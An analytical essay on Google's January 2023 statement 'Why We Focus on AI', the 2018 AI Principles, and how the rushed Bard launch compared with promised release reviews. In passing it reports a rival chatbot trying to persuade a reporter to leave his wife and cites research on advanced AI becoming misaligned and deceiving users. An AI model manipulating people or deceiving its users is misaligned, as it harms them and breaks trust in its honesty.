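# Google's January 2023 Essay "Why We Focus on AI (and to What End)"

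## Why Google published the essay in January 2023

*Why we focus on AI (and to what end)* is a nine-page essay that Google published on 16 January 2023, seven weeks after its rival OpenAI released ChatGPT. Five of Google's leaders signed it: James Manyika, Jeff Dean, Demis Hassabis, Marian Croak and Sundar Pichai. In it they explain why the company develops AI, what they think can go wrong and how they plan to act. The essay still matters because the five describe the checks that a Google AI system goes through before launch, and they did so only weeks before the company hurried to announce its own chatbot, Bard. Google also took its motto for AI, "bold and responsible", from the essay. In 2025 Google reused the essay's language when it revised its AI Principles and removed from them a list of uses it had ruled out.

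Google published the essay as a web page and a PDF, with a short preview on its blog. The web page was still online in August 2026. The Google-hosted PDF links to a responsibility report from February 2025, so the company has updated the PDF since publishing the essay.

### The five signatories

Pichai was chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, and still is. Manyika had joined only in 2022, as Google's first head of technology and society, a job that Gerrit De Vynck of the Washington Post described as part ambassador and part internal strategist. Manyika was born in Zimbabwe, earned a doctorate in AI at Oxford, and came to Google after a career at the consultancy McKinsey. Dean led Google's AI research. Hassabis ran DeepMind, the London laboratory he co-founded in 2010 and Google bought in 2014. Croak was the vice president for responsible AI.

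In April 2023 Hassabis took charge of Google's core AI research, Manyika took over the rest of the research division, and Dean became chief scientist. In June 2026 Manyika's Google author page listed him as senior vice president for research, labs, technology and society.

On 5 August 2026, Hassabis and Dean announced within moments of each other that they were giving up their posts. Hassabis handed the daily running of Google DeepMind to its chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Dean said he was leaving after 27 years to found Discovery Loop, a company in which Google will invest, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*. The changes came amid delayed models, a run of departures and an internal fight over defence contracts, as Sen (2026) recounted in *The end of an era at Google DeepMind*. Dean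 told the New York Times that the new company might make decisions "not necessarily in the company's purist financial interests". The essay he had co-signed in January 2023 credited Google's AI Principles with putting safety and the avoidance of harm "above business considerations".

### The AI Principles of 2018

Those principles came out of a dispute over military work. In March 2018 the news site Gizmodo revealed that Google was helping the US Defense Department with Project Maven, a programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google replied that its technology was for "non-offensive uses only". In an open letter to Pichai, which Global News reprinted, employees wrote that "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the project and to publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. By April more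 than 3,000 employees had signed, and in May about a dozen resigned, according to press reports that Fortune (2018) collected, though other accounts put the resignations in the dozens. Google decided not to renew the contract.

Pichai published the 2018 Principles on 7 June. 9to5Google reported that day, in *Google's AI principles focus on social benefits & accountability*, that he had worked on them with the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and other senior executives since the protest began. The Principles open with seven objectives. AI should be socially beneficial, avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, be built and tested for safety, be accountable to people, incorporate privacy by design, meet high scientific standards, and be available for uses that accord with these principles. Under social benefit, Google said it would go ahead where it believed the likely benefits "substantially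 exceed the foreseeable risks and downsides".

After the objectives came the 2018 prohibitions, four kinds of application that Google said it would not design or deploy:

- technologies that cause, or are likely to cause, overall harm. Where the risk of harm was material, Google would proceed only if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, and would build in safety constraints;
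- weapons, and other technologies whose principal purpose or implementation is to injure people or directly facilitate their injury;
- surveillance technologies that collect or use information in breach of internationally accepted norms;
- anything whose purpose runs against widely accepted principles of human rights and international law.

The ban on overall harm in effect lets Google decide whether a technology's benefits outweigh its harms. The bans on weapons, surveillance and unlawful purposes involve no such weighing, but they depend on terms that Google left undefined. Kelleher (2018) complained on the day of publication, in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, that it was unclear which weapons have injury as their "principal purpose" and whose norms of surveillance would count.

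Pichai also wrote that, although Google would not develop AI for use in weapons, it would continue working with governments and the military in many other areas, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The staff had asked for a ban on warfare technology of any kind, so this was much less than they wanted. It is not clear that the prohibitions would have covered even Project Maven. Software that labels objects in drone footage is not itself a weapon, and whether it "directly" facilitates injury depends on how the military uses the labels.

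Pichai still described the principles as "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development" rather than theoretical concepts, and wrote that they would affect business decisions. 9to5Google reported his hope that the rules would stand the test of time. The PDF edition, Google's *AI Principles*, ends more cautiously, with a warning that its list of prohibitions "may evolve".

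### LaMDA, ChatGPT and the "code red"

Google had most of what it needed for a chatbot well before ChatGPT appeared. In 2017 its researchers published the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, and the company used it mainly to improve existing products such as Search. In 2021 it announced LaMDA, a language model built for conversation. The public could first try LaMDA in August 2022, through an app called AI Test Kitchen. Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn't Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* explained that Google limited users to a set of structured scenarios.

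Pichai explained on the podcast Cheeky Pint in April 2026 why Google had released so little. He called LaMDA an early version of ChatGPT, and recalled that one engineer who talked to it came to believe it was sentient. But Google had not fully trained any version with human feedback, the technique of adjusting a model according to people's ratings of its answers. The version Pichai saw was "a lot more toxic", he said, and "We couldn't have possibly put it out at that time." He was speaking more than three years after the event about a race his company had lost, which may have affected what he said. But his account fits the experience of the novelist Robin Sloan, who tested a Google writing assistant before ChatGPT came out and told Fortune (2023) that it was impressive at first and then let him down "in a thousand little ways".

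OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and more than a million people had used it within five days. On 5 December, Manyika spoke at a Fortune conference about accelerating AI breakthroughs and the "extraordinary range of risks and challenges" that came with them. Robison (2022) quoted that phrase in the headline of *Google SVP says A.I. breakthroughs are accelerating*.

Google's own staff were less patient. At a company-wide meeting that month, reported by CNBC, an employee asked whether Google had missed an opportunity, since it had "had LaMDA for a while". Dean replied that the company had to move "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk". Bienasz relayed the exchange in *'It's Super Important We Get This Right'*. Dean was mostly worried about accuracy. He said that such models can make things up when they are unsure, and that for anything resembling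 search "the factuality issues are really important", as BGR quoted in *Google Won't Risk Its Reputation To Launch A ChatGPT Rival*. Unlike OpenAI, Google had a search engine that people trusted, and a chatbot that invented facts under the same brand could reduce that trust.

At the same meeting, about a month before the essay was published, Pichai said Google had a lot planned for 2023. He then said, in a remark Bienasz also relayed, that the company needed "to be bold and responsible" in this area and had to balance the two.

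Before Christmas the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Pichai had "upended the work of numerous groups" in response to ChatGPT, and staff from research, Trust and Safety (which deals with harmful uses of Google's products) and other departments had orders to help build and release AI prototypes in time for a May conference. Li summarised the report in *Google at 'code red' over ChatGPT*. One idea for containing the risk was to limit prototypes to 500,000 users. *Google faces chatbot challenge to search dominance* (Hemmadi, 2022) repeated the Times's report that an executive had called the response to chatbots make or break for the company.

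In the same month, Dean was asking employees for patience and management was moving them onto products that had to ship quickly. I don't think either was a pretence.

Both the doubts about quality and the commercial threat were real. Li noted that Google's search and advertising business was at stake if people came to prefer asking a bot. This is a third possible reason for holding LaMDA back, though neither Dean nor Pichai gave it in the reported parts of the meeting. Pichai has continued to cite quality. In the autumn of 2025 he said that in a different world Google would probably have launched its chatbot a few months later, and that in 2022 "It still had a lot of issues" (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges*).

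### Publication and first reactions

The essay appeared during this scramble, four days before Pichai announced that Alphabet would cut about 12,000 jobs, 6% of its workforce. *Alphabet's layoff notice shows Microsoft and OpenAI are getting under the Google parent's skin* (Carpenter, 2023) described the announcement as a sign of the pressure from OpenAI and its backer Microsoft, and noted that Page and Brin had come back to help.

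The AI news site The Decoder, in *Google's top management takes position on AI progress*, called the essay's timing "more exciting than its content" and found no new insights in its nine pages, which mostly repeated what Google had said before. It suggested that readers could see the essay as an explanation of why Google had not yet answered ChatGPT, and perhaps as reassurance for investors. It also raised a possibility that the signatories did not discuss, the "innovator's dilemma", in which an established company holds back a new technology because it would undercut the company's main business.

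The Decoder's reading is an inference. Manyika and his co-signatories mention neither ChatGPT nor OpenAI in the essay, and none of them has publicly said that ChatGPT prompted it. But the text does offer some support for the inference. The five signatories list releasing AI "too early or with insufficient testing" as a risk, and they name LaMDA as a system to which Google takes a "differentiated and careful approach". Dean had defended the same caution at a staff meeting in December. The five also promise "new innovative experiences" in 2023, much as Pichai had done at that meeting.

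De Vynck's reporting suggests an older origin. He traced the phrase "bold and responsible" to discussions "going back months" between Manyika, Pichai and a small group of executives that included Dean, Croak and Hassabis. All five signed the essay. He gave no starting date, but months of talks before mid-January could easily have begun before ChatGPT's release. The exact phrase appears in the editor's note that Google placed above the blog preview, while the essay itself uses "boldly and responsibly". Rebecca Johnson, an AI ethics researcher at the University of Sydney who had spent time at Google as a visiting researcher, told De Vynck that the phrase "just sounds like a slogan".

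The two accounts are compatible, since executives may have worked on the ideas for much of 2022 and then found a pressing reason to publish them in January. Pichai was already using the phrase in December, in reply to employees who asked why LaMDA was not yet a product.

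## What the essay promises, and how firmly

After a short introduction, Manyika and colleagues explain in five parts why Google develops AI, what it hopes to achieve, which risks it sees, what it means by responsible AI, and why it needs other people's help. Their commitments vary greatly in how easily an outsider could check them. Some include a number. Others describe a practice, such as testing or publishing, that Google could continue or stop. A few are aims so broad that no evidence could contradict them.

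### Why Google develops AI, and to what end

The first part of "Why We Focus on AI" bases its argument on AI's wide range of uses. It calls AI a "foundational and transformational technology" that can improve medical diagnosis, climate forecasts, office work and most of the products Google already offers. It concludes that Google cannot fulfil its mission of organising the world's information without AI.

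That is a good reason for Google to use AI, but a weaker one for it to build ever more capable frontier AI, because many of the essay's best examples are specialised systems, such as those that map proteins or predict floods.

In the second part, the signatories argue that research at the "state of the art" widens what Google can put into its products, and that the products produce "sustaining value that enables us to continue investing". "Sustaining value" presumably means revenue, so the products that come from research would fund more research. Google also wants to apply AI to its internal operations and to help outside partners use it against problems such as natural disasters and disease. The signatories treat profit as a means to all this, but they don't consider what Google should do if the most profitable AI is not the most useful.

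### A thousand languages and 150 countries

The essay's most definite commitment is about languages. The five write that Google is "committed to building a model" for the 1,000 most-spoken languages, which would improve access "for billions of people". Google had already announced this as a multi-year effort in November 2022, starting from a speech model trained on 400 languages, as Gizmodo reported in *Google Will Undertake Ambitious “1,000 Languages Initiative”*. The five describe the same model as "capable of" 400 languages, which is a stronger claim, because a model can be trained on a language and still handle it badly.

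Google has not yet shown that it has kept the promise, though it never set a deadline. Google Research's page *More languages. Fewer barriers*, which was online in August 2026, still describes 1,000 languages as something the company is working towards, "and ideally thousands more". The page gives no total and refers readers to each product's help pages. Google Translate works for almost 250 languages, according to *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* (Yao, 2026). That figure is only a rough measure of progress, because the promise was about a model, which may handle languages that no product offers yet.

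The unfinished part may also matter less than it appears from the numbers. Yao writes that Translate already supports 95% of the world's population. If so, the next 750 languages would add at most about 400 million people, which is a lot but not billions. The 95% may be too high, though, if it includes people who can use Translate only in a second language. Google Research also counts about 1,300 languages with at least 100,000 speakers each, so even a model for 1,000 would leave out some sizeable communities.

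Google's newer descriptions of its goal are harder to quantify. A summary of Manyika (2026), *AI for everyone in every language*, describes moving beyond text translation to models that understand languages "exactly as they are expressed".

Flood forecasting has gone much better. The essay lists it as an achievement "so far", in more than 20 countries, and sets no target for it. Google expanded the forecasts to 80 countries and 460 million people later in 2023 (*Helping more people stay safe with flood forecasting*), and to 100 countries and 700 million people in 2024 (*How we're helping partners with improved and expanded AI-based flood forecasting*). By 2026, Google's river forecasts covered more than 2 billion people in 150 countries, and it was adding warnings of flash floods in cities up to 24 hours ahead (Google Research's *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting*).

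Google's *Progress Report* (2026) was still using the figure of 700 million in February 2026. The most likely explanation for the difference between this and the 2 billion figure is that Google counts two different things, since the 2 billion applies only to "the most significant" river floods. All of the figures count people who live where Google issues forecasts, not people who received a warning or got out in time because of it. Even so, Google has gone far beyond what it reported in the essay.

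### Sharing research

"Why We Focus on AI (and to What End)" also says that Google expands the field by "sharing major breakthroughs", including papers, open-source software and datasets. Google decides which breakthroughs are major and when to release them, and a paper published two years late would still satisfy the wording. Outsiders can therefore check whether Google publishes, but they can't easily judge whether it publishes enough.

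Google had a strong record of sharing its research. The signatories put the transformer first in their list of contributions "leveraged by many at and beyond Google", and OpenAI built ChatGPT on it. De Vynck reported that by the summer of 2023 all eight researchers who wrote the transformer paper had left Google. The essay's best example of sharing is therefore also a good commercial argument for sharing less, and the signatories do not say how Google would decide between sharing and holding back.

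The *Progress Report* lists plenty of research that Google published in 2025, including a framework for testing whether AI can carry out cyberattacks, a set of security principles for AI agents and a suite of accuracy tests for language models. This work is useful, and rivals can use it too. But most of it is research on safety and evaluation, which Google can share without giving up much. The list doesn't show whether Google still publishes the methods behind its strongest models as freely as it did in 2017, which is the harder test.

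Research can also embarrass the company that pays for it. In 2020 Google fired the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru after she argued in a paper that its AI could pick up racism and sexism from its training data. De Vynck reported that Google also fired Margaret Mitchell, one of Gebru's co-authors, and that the firings undercut its reputation for tolerating academic dissent. The five do not promise in the essay to publish findings that count against Google's products.

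### Nine risks

In the third part the signatories turn to what can go wrong. They list nine kinds of risk:

- AI that does not perform as intended, whether in safety, quality or accuracy;
- inappropriate or irresponsible use of data;
- unsafe deployment, for example "too early or with insufficient testing";
- misapplication or harmful use by developers or users;
- social biases and discrimination;
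- cybersecurity risks;
- "information hazards", such as misinformation and statements with no basis in fact;
- the impression of abilities that the AI lacks, as when people take conversational AI to have human traits;
- inequality and other social and economic harm, including in the labour market.

The essay's list of risks has no ranking and no estimates of how likely or how bad each one is. Google was still more candid than it had to be, because the list includes releasing a system too early, a mistake Google itself could make. The warning about attributing human traits to AI systems also applied to Google, where an engineer had come to believe that LaMDA was sentient.

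The five signatories omit some large risks, including weapons and surveillance, although Google's 2018 Principles included prohibitions on both. They also don't mention loss of control, the possibility that an advanced AI system acts against its makers' intentions and they cannot stop it. All of these could fit under the essay's broader headings, since a weapon is arguably a harmful use and an uncontrollable system does not perform as intended. But the signatories illustrate those headings with ordinary product failures, and a reader would not guess from these examples that anyone at Google was worried about catastrophe.

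Manyika, one of the essay's signatories, went further in May 2023, when he and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement on AI risk. It called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war", as Futurism quoted it in *Bad things could happen*.

Manyika had talked about risk quite differently earlier that month. The interviewer for Marketplace's *Google's “bold and responsible” approach to AI* (2023) mentioned people who warned of AI destroying civilisation, and asked what kept him up at night. He named inaccurate, toxic or biased outputs, then misuse such as deepfakes, and finally "second-order effects" that society does not yet understand. The last could include almost anything, but he did not mention extinction.

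In the essay, the five wrote at length about AI's long-term benefits, including help with "humanity's greatest challenges", but gave its long-term dangers no comparable treatment. This weakens the innocent explanation for the gap, which is that the essay is a company document about products Google was building or selling, while the statement was a short declaration by individuals about where AI might lead.

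Google has since written about those dangers under its own name. The *Progress Report* describes research, published in April 2025, on how highly capable AI systems might become misaligned and deceive their users. The research is based on the assumption that such systems could arrive by 2030.

### Responsible AI and the 2018 Principles

The fourth part of "Why We Focus on AI (and to What End)" matters most for judging what Google committed itself to. It argues that a company which leads in AI must also lead in "state-of-the-art responsible AI", and it sets out how Google tries to do so. The first item is a focus on AI that "benefits users and society". It is hard to imagine what would count as failing at this. A Washington Post investigation found that several chatbots, including Bard, had recommended dangerously low-calorie diets and even tapeworms to people who wanted to lose weight. Google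 could answer that Bard also helped millions of others, and both claims could be true. The essay does not specify how much benefit is enough, who measures it, or whether one group's gain makes up for another's harm.

Other items describe things that Google does, which outsiders can partly check against its reports. The essay promises "adversarial" testing, in which staff try to make a system misbehave before real attackers do. The *Progress Report* states that one Google team completed more than 350 such exercises in 2025, across text, audio, images and video. This is good evidence that the testing takes place, but it would be better evidence of safety if Google also reported how many serious faults the team found and how often those faults delayed a launch. The essay also promises "regular updates" on the AI Principles, and Google has continued to publish these updates. It mentions regular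 internal reviews too, but outsiders see much less of those.

The five then make their strongest claim about the past. They write that in 2018 Google was among the first companies to adopt principles that "put beneficial use, users, safety, and avoidance of harms above business considerations". The 2018 text contains no such ranking. Pichai promised only that the Principles "will impact our business decisions", which they could do without overriding everything else. Under the first objective, Google weighs benefits against risks, considering "a broad range of social and economic factors".

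Suppose a chatbot would help many people, make a lot of money and seriously mislead a few users. If safety ranks above business, the earnings cannot count in favour of launching it until Google has dealt with the harm. Under the 2018 approach of weighing benefits against harms, Google may launch it if the total benefit is large enough.

The benefits in the 2018 text are benefits to society, and Google did not list its own profits among them, so the two documents don't flatly contradict each other. But the 2018 text contains no guidance on what Google should do when safety and revenue conflict, although the essay attributes such guidance to it.

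The essay is weaker than the 2018 AI Principles on what Google would refuse to do. It describes the Principles as "grounded in beneficial uses and avoidance of harm" but never restates their prohibitions, so someone who read only the essay would not learn that Google had ruled out weapons. The omission changed nothing at the time, because the prohibitions remained in force in January 2023, but it shows that Google's leaders could summarise the Principles without the part that employees had protested to get.

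Two further clauses loosen the commitments. The first is a promise to "continually interpret and update these principles and processes" as Google learns more. Some flexibility is sensible, because nobody writing rules in 2018 could have foreseen every later system. But the five do not specify who may change the Principles, whether outsiders will have a say, or whether any part is permanent. In 2018 Google reserved the right to change its list of prohibitions, and the five extend that freedom to all the Principles.

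The second clause ends the fourth part, where Manyika and colleagues say they want to work in ways that "help shape but don't slow down innovation". This is hard to reconcile with their own list of risks, because when a company is about to release a system too early, the remedy is to release it later. A more charitable reading is that they aim to build safety in from the start so that delays become rare, and they apply the clause only to innovation that "can benefit people and society". But developers usually find out whether a system is beneficial by testing it, which takes time. They never say plainly in the essay that Google will hold back a promising product when the tests go badly.

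### A collective effort

In the short fifth part, the signatories admit that "we don't have all the answers" and argue that companies, governments, researchers and users must work together on standards, regulation, privacy, security and safety research. Much of this is right, since Google cannot write the law or prevent another company from releasing a dangerous model. Manyika likewise told Marketplace that governments would have to be involved, because other people might misuse the technology.

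But when a task is shared, no single company has to answer for it. "Why We Focus on AI (and to What End)" calls for regulation that "encourage[s] innovation" and prevents misuse, and for "practical accountability mechanisms". It does not name a regulator, auditor or court that Google would accept as a check on its own launches. It also commits Google to no particular law and leaves the company to decide when a system is ready.

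### What "bold and responsible" means

The essay's best-known legacy is its motto, "bold and responsible". According to De Vynck, the phrase turned up during 2023 in every executive interview about AI and in Google's quarterly financial reports. Pichai used it in May at I/O, the company's annual developer conference, when he announced that Google was "reimagining all our core products", including Search. The Daily Beast's *Google Wants to Play Both Sides of the AI Arms Race* judged from the conference that the company was much more interested in launching products than in the responsibility it talked about. Google was still using the phrase to describe its approach in February 2026, in *AI Impact Summit 2026*.

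Rebecca Johnson, the AI ethics researcher who thought it sounded like a slogan, also asked De Vynck, "What does it mean honestly?" Manyika has given more than one answer. In *Being bold on AI means being responsible from the start* (2023), he defined the approach as maximising AI's benefits to society while addressing the challenges. He conceded a "natural tension between the two" and argued that Google should embrace it. He later told De Vynck that being bold "doesn't mean hurry up" but means doing useful things for everybody.

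These answers don't fit together very well. If "bold" only means useful, it hardly conflicts with being responsible, since nobody objects to a product for being too useful. Critics take "bold" to mean moving fast, or releasing a new technology to many people before anyone fully understands it, and that does conflict with being responsible. Tamara Kneese, a senior researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, told De Vynck that Google's AI products were "already causing harm" and complained that big technology companies call for regulation while "quickly shipping products with little to no oversight".

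Manyika replies to this sort of criticism that a company can be bold for long only if it is responsible "from the start". This is plausible as a claim about Google's own interests, because Google depends on people's trust and a bad enough failure could hurt it more than a late launch. The argument is weaker when the harm falls on people who are not Google's customers, or when a rival can win the market by moving first, and Google faced such a rival when it published the essay.

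Manyika did give one example of the tension leading to a real restriction. Google had built an experimental service, Universal Translator, that dubs a video into another language and matches the speaker's lip movements to the new words. It could help people follow lectures in languages they don't speak, but it could also produce convincing deepfakes. Google added safeguards and, Manyika said, offered the service only to authorised partners.

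## How the launch of Bard compares with the promised review

Google probably lost little by restricting Universal Translator. Bard was a harder test of its caution, because ChatGPT already had a huge audience and Google's search business was at risk. Google announced Bard only three weeks after publishing the essay, so the launch is also a good check on the release review the essay describes.

### The steps of release review

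Manyika and colleagues scatter the parts of this review through a long list of practices. In the rough order in which a product would meet them, they are:

1. Google assesses the project against the 2018 Principles, from the choice of research through to the finished product.
2. Teams hold "readiness reviews" and measure the system against benchmarks for responsible AI.
3. Testers try to make the system misbehave.
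4. Some outsiders try it, as they did with LaMDA in AI Test Kitchen, and Google collects their feedback.
5. The Responsible Innovation team, which covers products, business and policy, gives its advice.
6. The Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of senior executives, reviews research and applications.
7. After launch, Google monitors the system so that it can deal with new problems quickly.

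The signatories credit these processes for Google's "differentiated and careful approach" to the language models LaMDA and PaLM and to Waymo's self-driving cars. They don't explain which steps are required, what counts as failing one, or who can stop a launch.

*Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation that appeared in Insurance Journal, reports that Google scored products in several categories to decide whether they were ready. In a few categories, such as child safety, a product needed a score of 100%. But two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary. The exceptions were research papers, Google Cloud's products and customer deals, and research in sensitive areas such as biometrics and children. If the employees were right, Google could have launched a chatbot for the general public without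 some of the steps described in the essay. Bard did get an ethics review, but what happened to the result is disputed.

### From the "green lane" to the public opening

The Advanced Technology Review Council was already under an order to hurry when the essay cited it. The New York Times, which called the order "an edict", reported in *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023) that Pichai decided within days of ChatGPT's release to prepare a set of AI products immediately. Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, had to persuade the council to give up its "customary caution".

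The council met less than two weeks after ChatGPT came out, according to a New York Times report carried by Deccan Herald. Jen Gennai, who directed the Responsible Innovation team, attended and later described the meeting to her staff. In a recording that the Times heard, she recalled Walker telling the executives, "This is the company priority", and then, "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." Some executives answered that they would maintain safety standards, according to the Times report that Communications Today reprinted as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*.

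Pichai had therefore told the council to speed up about a month before he signed an essay that cited it as an example of Google's regular reviews. Dean, who also signed the essay, was on the council. The order doesn't prove that the council stopped doing its job, but readers of the essay would have wanted to know about the order.

On 20 January 2023, four days after the essay appeared, the New York Times described an internal Google slide presentation that set out a "Green Lane" to speed up product approvals by the staff who check AI for fairness and ethics. Google also planned to let development teams do some reviews themselves, and to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase". Altman was a competitor, but his reading is hard to dispute, given that the plan was meant to speed up approvals.

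The slides suggest that Google was lowering some standards as well as fast-tracking reviews. For a version of its search engine with chatbot features, Google prioritized getting facts right, ensuring safety and getting rid of misinformation. According to the text in Deccan Herald, standards were lower for other products, where Google would try to curb problems such as hate speech and misinformation without expecting to prevent them. A Google spokesperson, Lily Lin, replied that the company was still testing its AI internally "to make sure it's helpful and safe".

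Pichai (2023) announced Bard on 6 February in *An important next step on our AI journey*. Google would open it first to "trusted testers" and then to the public "in the coming weeks". He promised that outside feedback and internal testing would make Bard's answers meet "a high bar for quality, safety and groundedness". He titled the post's last section "Bold and responsible".

Two days later Reuters found a mistake in Google's advertisement. Bard's answer in a short Twitter video suggested that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. The European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope had done so in 2004. Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 9% that day and the company lost $100 billion in market value, as Coulter and Bensinger reported in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*. They also attributed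 the fall to a Google event that day that failed to impress investors, so the mistake probably explains only part of it.

A Google spokesperson said that the telescope error showed the importance of "a rigorous testing process, something that we're kicking off this week". This defence was awkward, since it meant that Google had advertised Bard's answers before its outside testers had started work. Even so, the error is little evidence about the ethics review, because anyone at Google could have caught it with a quick search and apparently nobody did one.

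Google's staff brought up the advertisement at a company meeting on 2 March. Jack Krawczyk, who led the Bard product, replied that "Bard has not launched" and that Google was still testing it. He also insisted that "Bard is not search" but conceded, "We can't stop users from trying to use it like search." *Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees* (Mollman, 2023) relayed these remarks from CNBC.

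Bard opened to the public on 21 March, less than three weeks after that meeting and about six weeks after the announcement. In *Try Bard and share your feedback*, Google vice-presidents Hsiao and Collins (2023) called it "an early experiment" and invited people in the United States and Britain to join a waiting list. The software developer Simon Willison (2023) wrote in *Google Bard is now live* that he and other people he had talked to got in within just a few hours.

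### The dispute over Bard's risk assessment

In April, The New York Times and Bloomberg reported on what had happened inside Google before the launch. The Times relied on 15 current and former employees of Google and Microsoft, and on internal documents from both companies. Bloomberg relied on 18 current and former Google workers and on internal documents. Some people may have talked to both, so the two numbers shouldn't be added together.

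One of Google's own testers called Bard "a pathological liar" and another called it "cringe-worthy". When one employee asked Bard how to land a plane, it regularly gave advice that would end in a crash. Another wrote that its answers on scuba diving "would likely result in serious injury or death". In February an employee posted a message that began "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch", and nearly 7,000 people viewed it, according to Insurance Journal.

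These quotations may not be typical. Futurism reported that Google had asked about 80,000 employees to test Bard, and a reporter could find a few damning remarks among that many testers of almost any product. But a chatbot that gives fatal diving advice is dangerous even if most testers like it.

At a meeting in December, Gennai prepared her team for compromises. She told them that some products might not need to reach 99% on "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, and that "80, 85 percent, or something" could be enough for a launch. Google was therefore already considering a lower threshold before it published the essay, and more than a month before it announced Bard.

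<br>

In March two reviewers on Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation of Bard. Two people familiar with the process told the Times that the reviewers had recommended blocking the launch, and that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Bloomberg's sources said she "overruled" an evaluation that found Bard was not ready because it could cause harm.

Gennai disputed this. She told the Times that because Bard was an experiment, reviewers were not supposed to say whether to proceed. She said she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms that needed consideration". She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone, and that she had sent the expanded analysis to senior leaders from product, research and business, who approved "a limited experimental launch" with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google told the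 Times that it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of those debates, and its spokesman Brian Gabriel said that responsible AI remained a top priority.

Both sides agree that reviewers raised serious risks, that Gennai changed their document, and that executives above her made the decision. In her published replies, she doesn't deny removing the recommendation, and her view that reviewers shouldn't have made one would explain why she did. Outsiders can't tell whether she made the risks look smaller, or whether the senior leaders knew that two reviewers wanted to stop the launch, without comparing the document before and after her changes. Neither news report reproduces it.

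Gennai's defence is in some ways more worrying than the accusation. If she was right about the rules, Google could call a product an experiment to stop its reviewers from recommending against the launch. Calling Bard an experiment did not make its answers safer. Employees also told Bloomberg that Google's leaders expected the public to forgive new products' faults if the company called them experiments.

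None of this broke an explicit promise, because "Why We Focus on AI (and to What End)" never said that reviewers could block a release. Google also carried out most of the steps the essay described. It tested Bard internally, gave it to outside testers and had the Responsible Innovation team assess it. But an objection from that team had little chance of stopping the launch once Pichai had made speed the priority.

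### Google's case for the launch

Google can reasonably defend the launch as cautious. It opened Bard in stages and, as Manyika told De Vynck, chose an older model that had gone through more training and adjustment over a stronger but unproven one. He had this kind of choice in mind when he said that being bold "doesn't mean hurry up". Pichai had said in February that Google chose a smaller model because it needed much less computing power and so could serve more users. Both reasons may be true, but the choice is weaker evidence of caution if Google would have made it anyway to save computing power.

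Google did launch Bard with safeguards. It capped the number of exchanges in a conversation, often showed several drafts of an answer, and put a "Google it" button under the chat so that people could check Bard's answers. A pop-up warned that Bard would not always get things right. Hsiao and Collins even included an example in their launch post of Bard getting a houseplant's scientific name wrong.

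Some Google employees told Bloomberg that the company had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors. An Associated Press reporter's test, published by Fortune (2023) six days after the opening, gives their view a little support. Bard showed none of the disturbing behaviour of the rival chatbot that had tried to persuade a New York Times reporter to leave his wife, though one reporter's conversation can't establish that a chatbot is safe.

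Google also moved more slowly than Microsoft, which had unveiled its Bing chatbot about six weeks before Bard opened, despite similar warnings from Microsoft's ethicists. But Google had become less cautious than it used to be. In 2020 it had judged a similar chatbot, Meena, too risky to release, three people told the Times. The technology had improved since then, but the commercial reasons for releasing it had also grown stronger.

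Margaret Mitchell, the former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, called the "experiment" label "a PR trick" that lets large companies reach millions of customers while avoiding responsibility if something goes wrong, as quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Google launches Bard, its answer to ChatGPT*. Google had fired her in 2021, so she was hardly neutral, but her point became stronger within months, when Bard was available in 40 languages and almost every country not under US sanctions and Google still called it an experiment.

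In July 2023 Debbie Weinstein, who ran Google in Britain, told the BBC that Bard wasn't the right tool for looking up particular facts. Fortune (2023) reported that she encouraged people to check Bard's answers with Google's search engine. This was honest advice, but Krawczyk had expected many users to ignore it.

### Bard against the essay's nine risks

The essay's list of risks is a fair standard for judging the launch of Bard because Google's leaders chose it themselves. Listing the risks was not a promise to avoid them all, however, and no company could have released a chatbot in 2023 without running into some of them.

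| Risk in the essay | Outcome with Bard | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Does not perform as intended | Occurred | Bard made factual errors in Google's own advertisement and launch post. |
| Misinformation and baseless statements | Occurred | Months after the launch, De Vynck reported that Bard often made up false information. |
| Bias and discrimination | Probably occurred, extent unknown | Hsiao and Collins admitted that biases and stereotypes sometimes show up in the outputs of language models. |
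| Release too early or with too little testing | Disputed | Two reviewers thought Bard was not ready, and senior leaders approved a limited launch. |
| Impression of human traits | Partly contained | Google limited Bard's claims to be human, but Bard told the reporter in Fortune that it was "excited" to see ChatGPT develop. |
| Harmful use | Unknown | Gennai's team had warned that chatbots could help people carry out mass harassment, but neither April report describes a case involving Bard. |
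| Cybersecurity | Unknown | The former Google researcher El Mahdi El Mhamdi warned that the biggest models are more vulnerable to attack, but the April reports describe no such attack on Bard. |
| Inappropriate use of data | Unknown | Neither of Google's launch posts lists the texts used to train Bard's model. |
| Inequality and harm to jobs | Unknown | It is very hard to separate one chatbot's effects from those of its rivals. |

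Google's clearest success, though incomplete, was in limiting Bard's human traits. The company tested for situations in which people might mistake Bard for a human and restricted how Bard referred to itself, according to Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023). The update came out at the end of the year, so Google may have added some of these restrictions after the "excited" reply in March.

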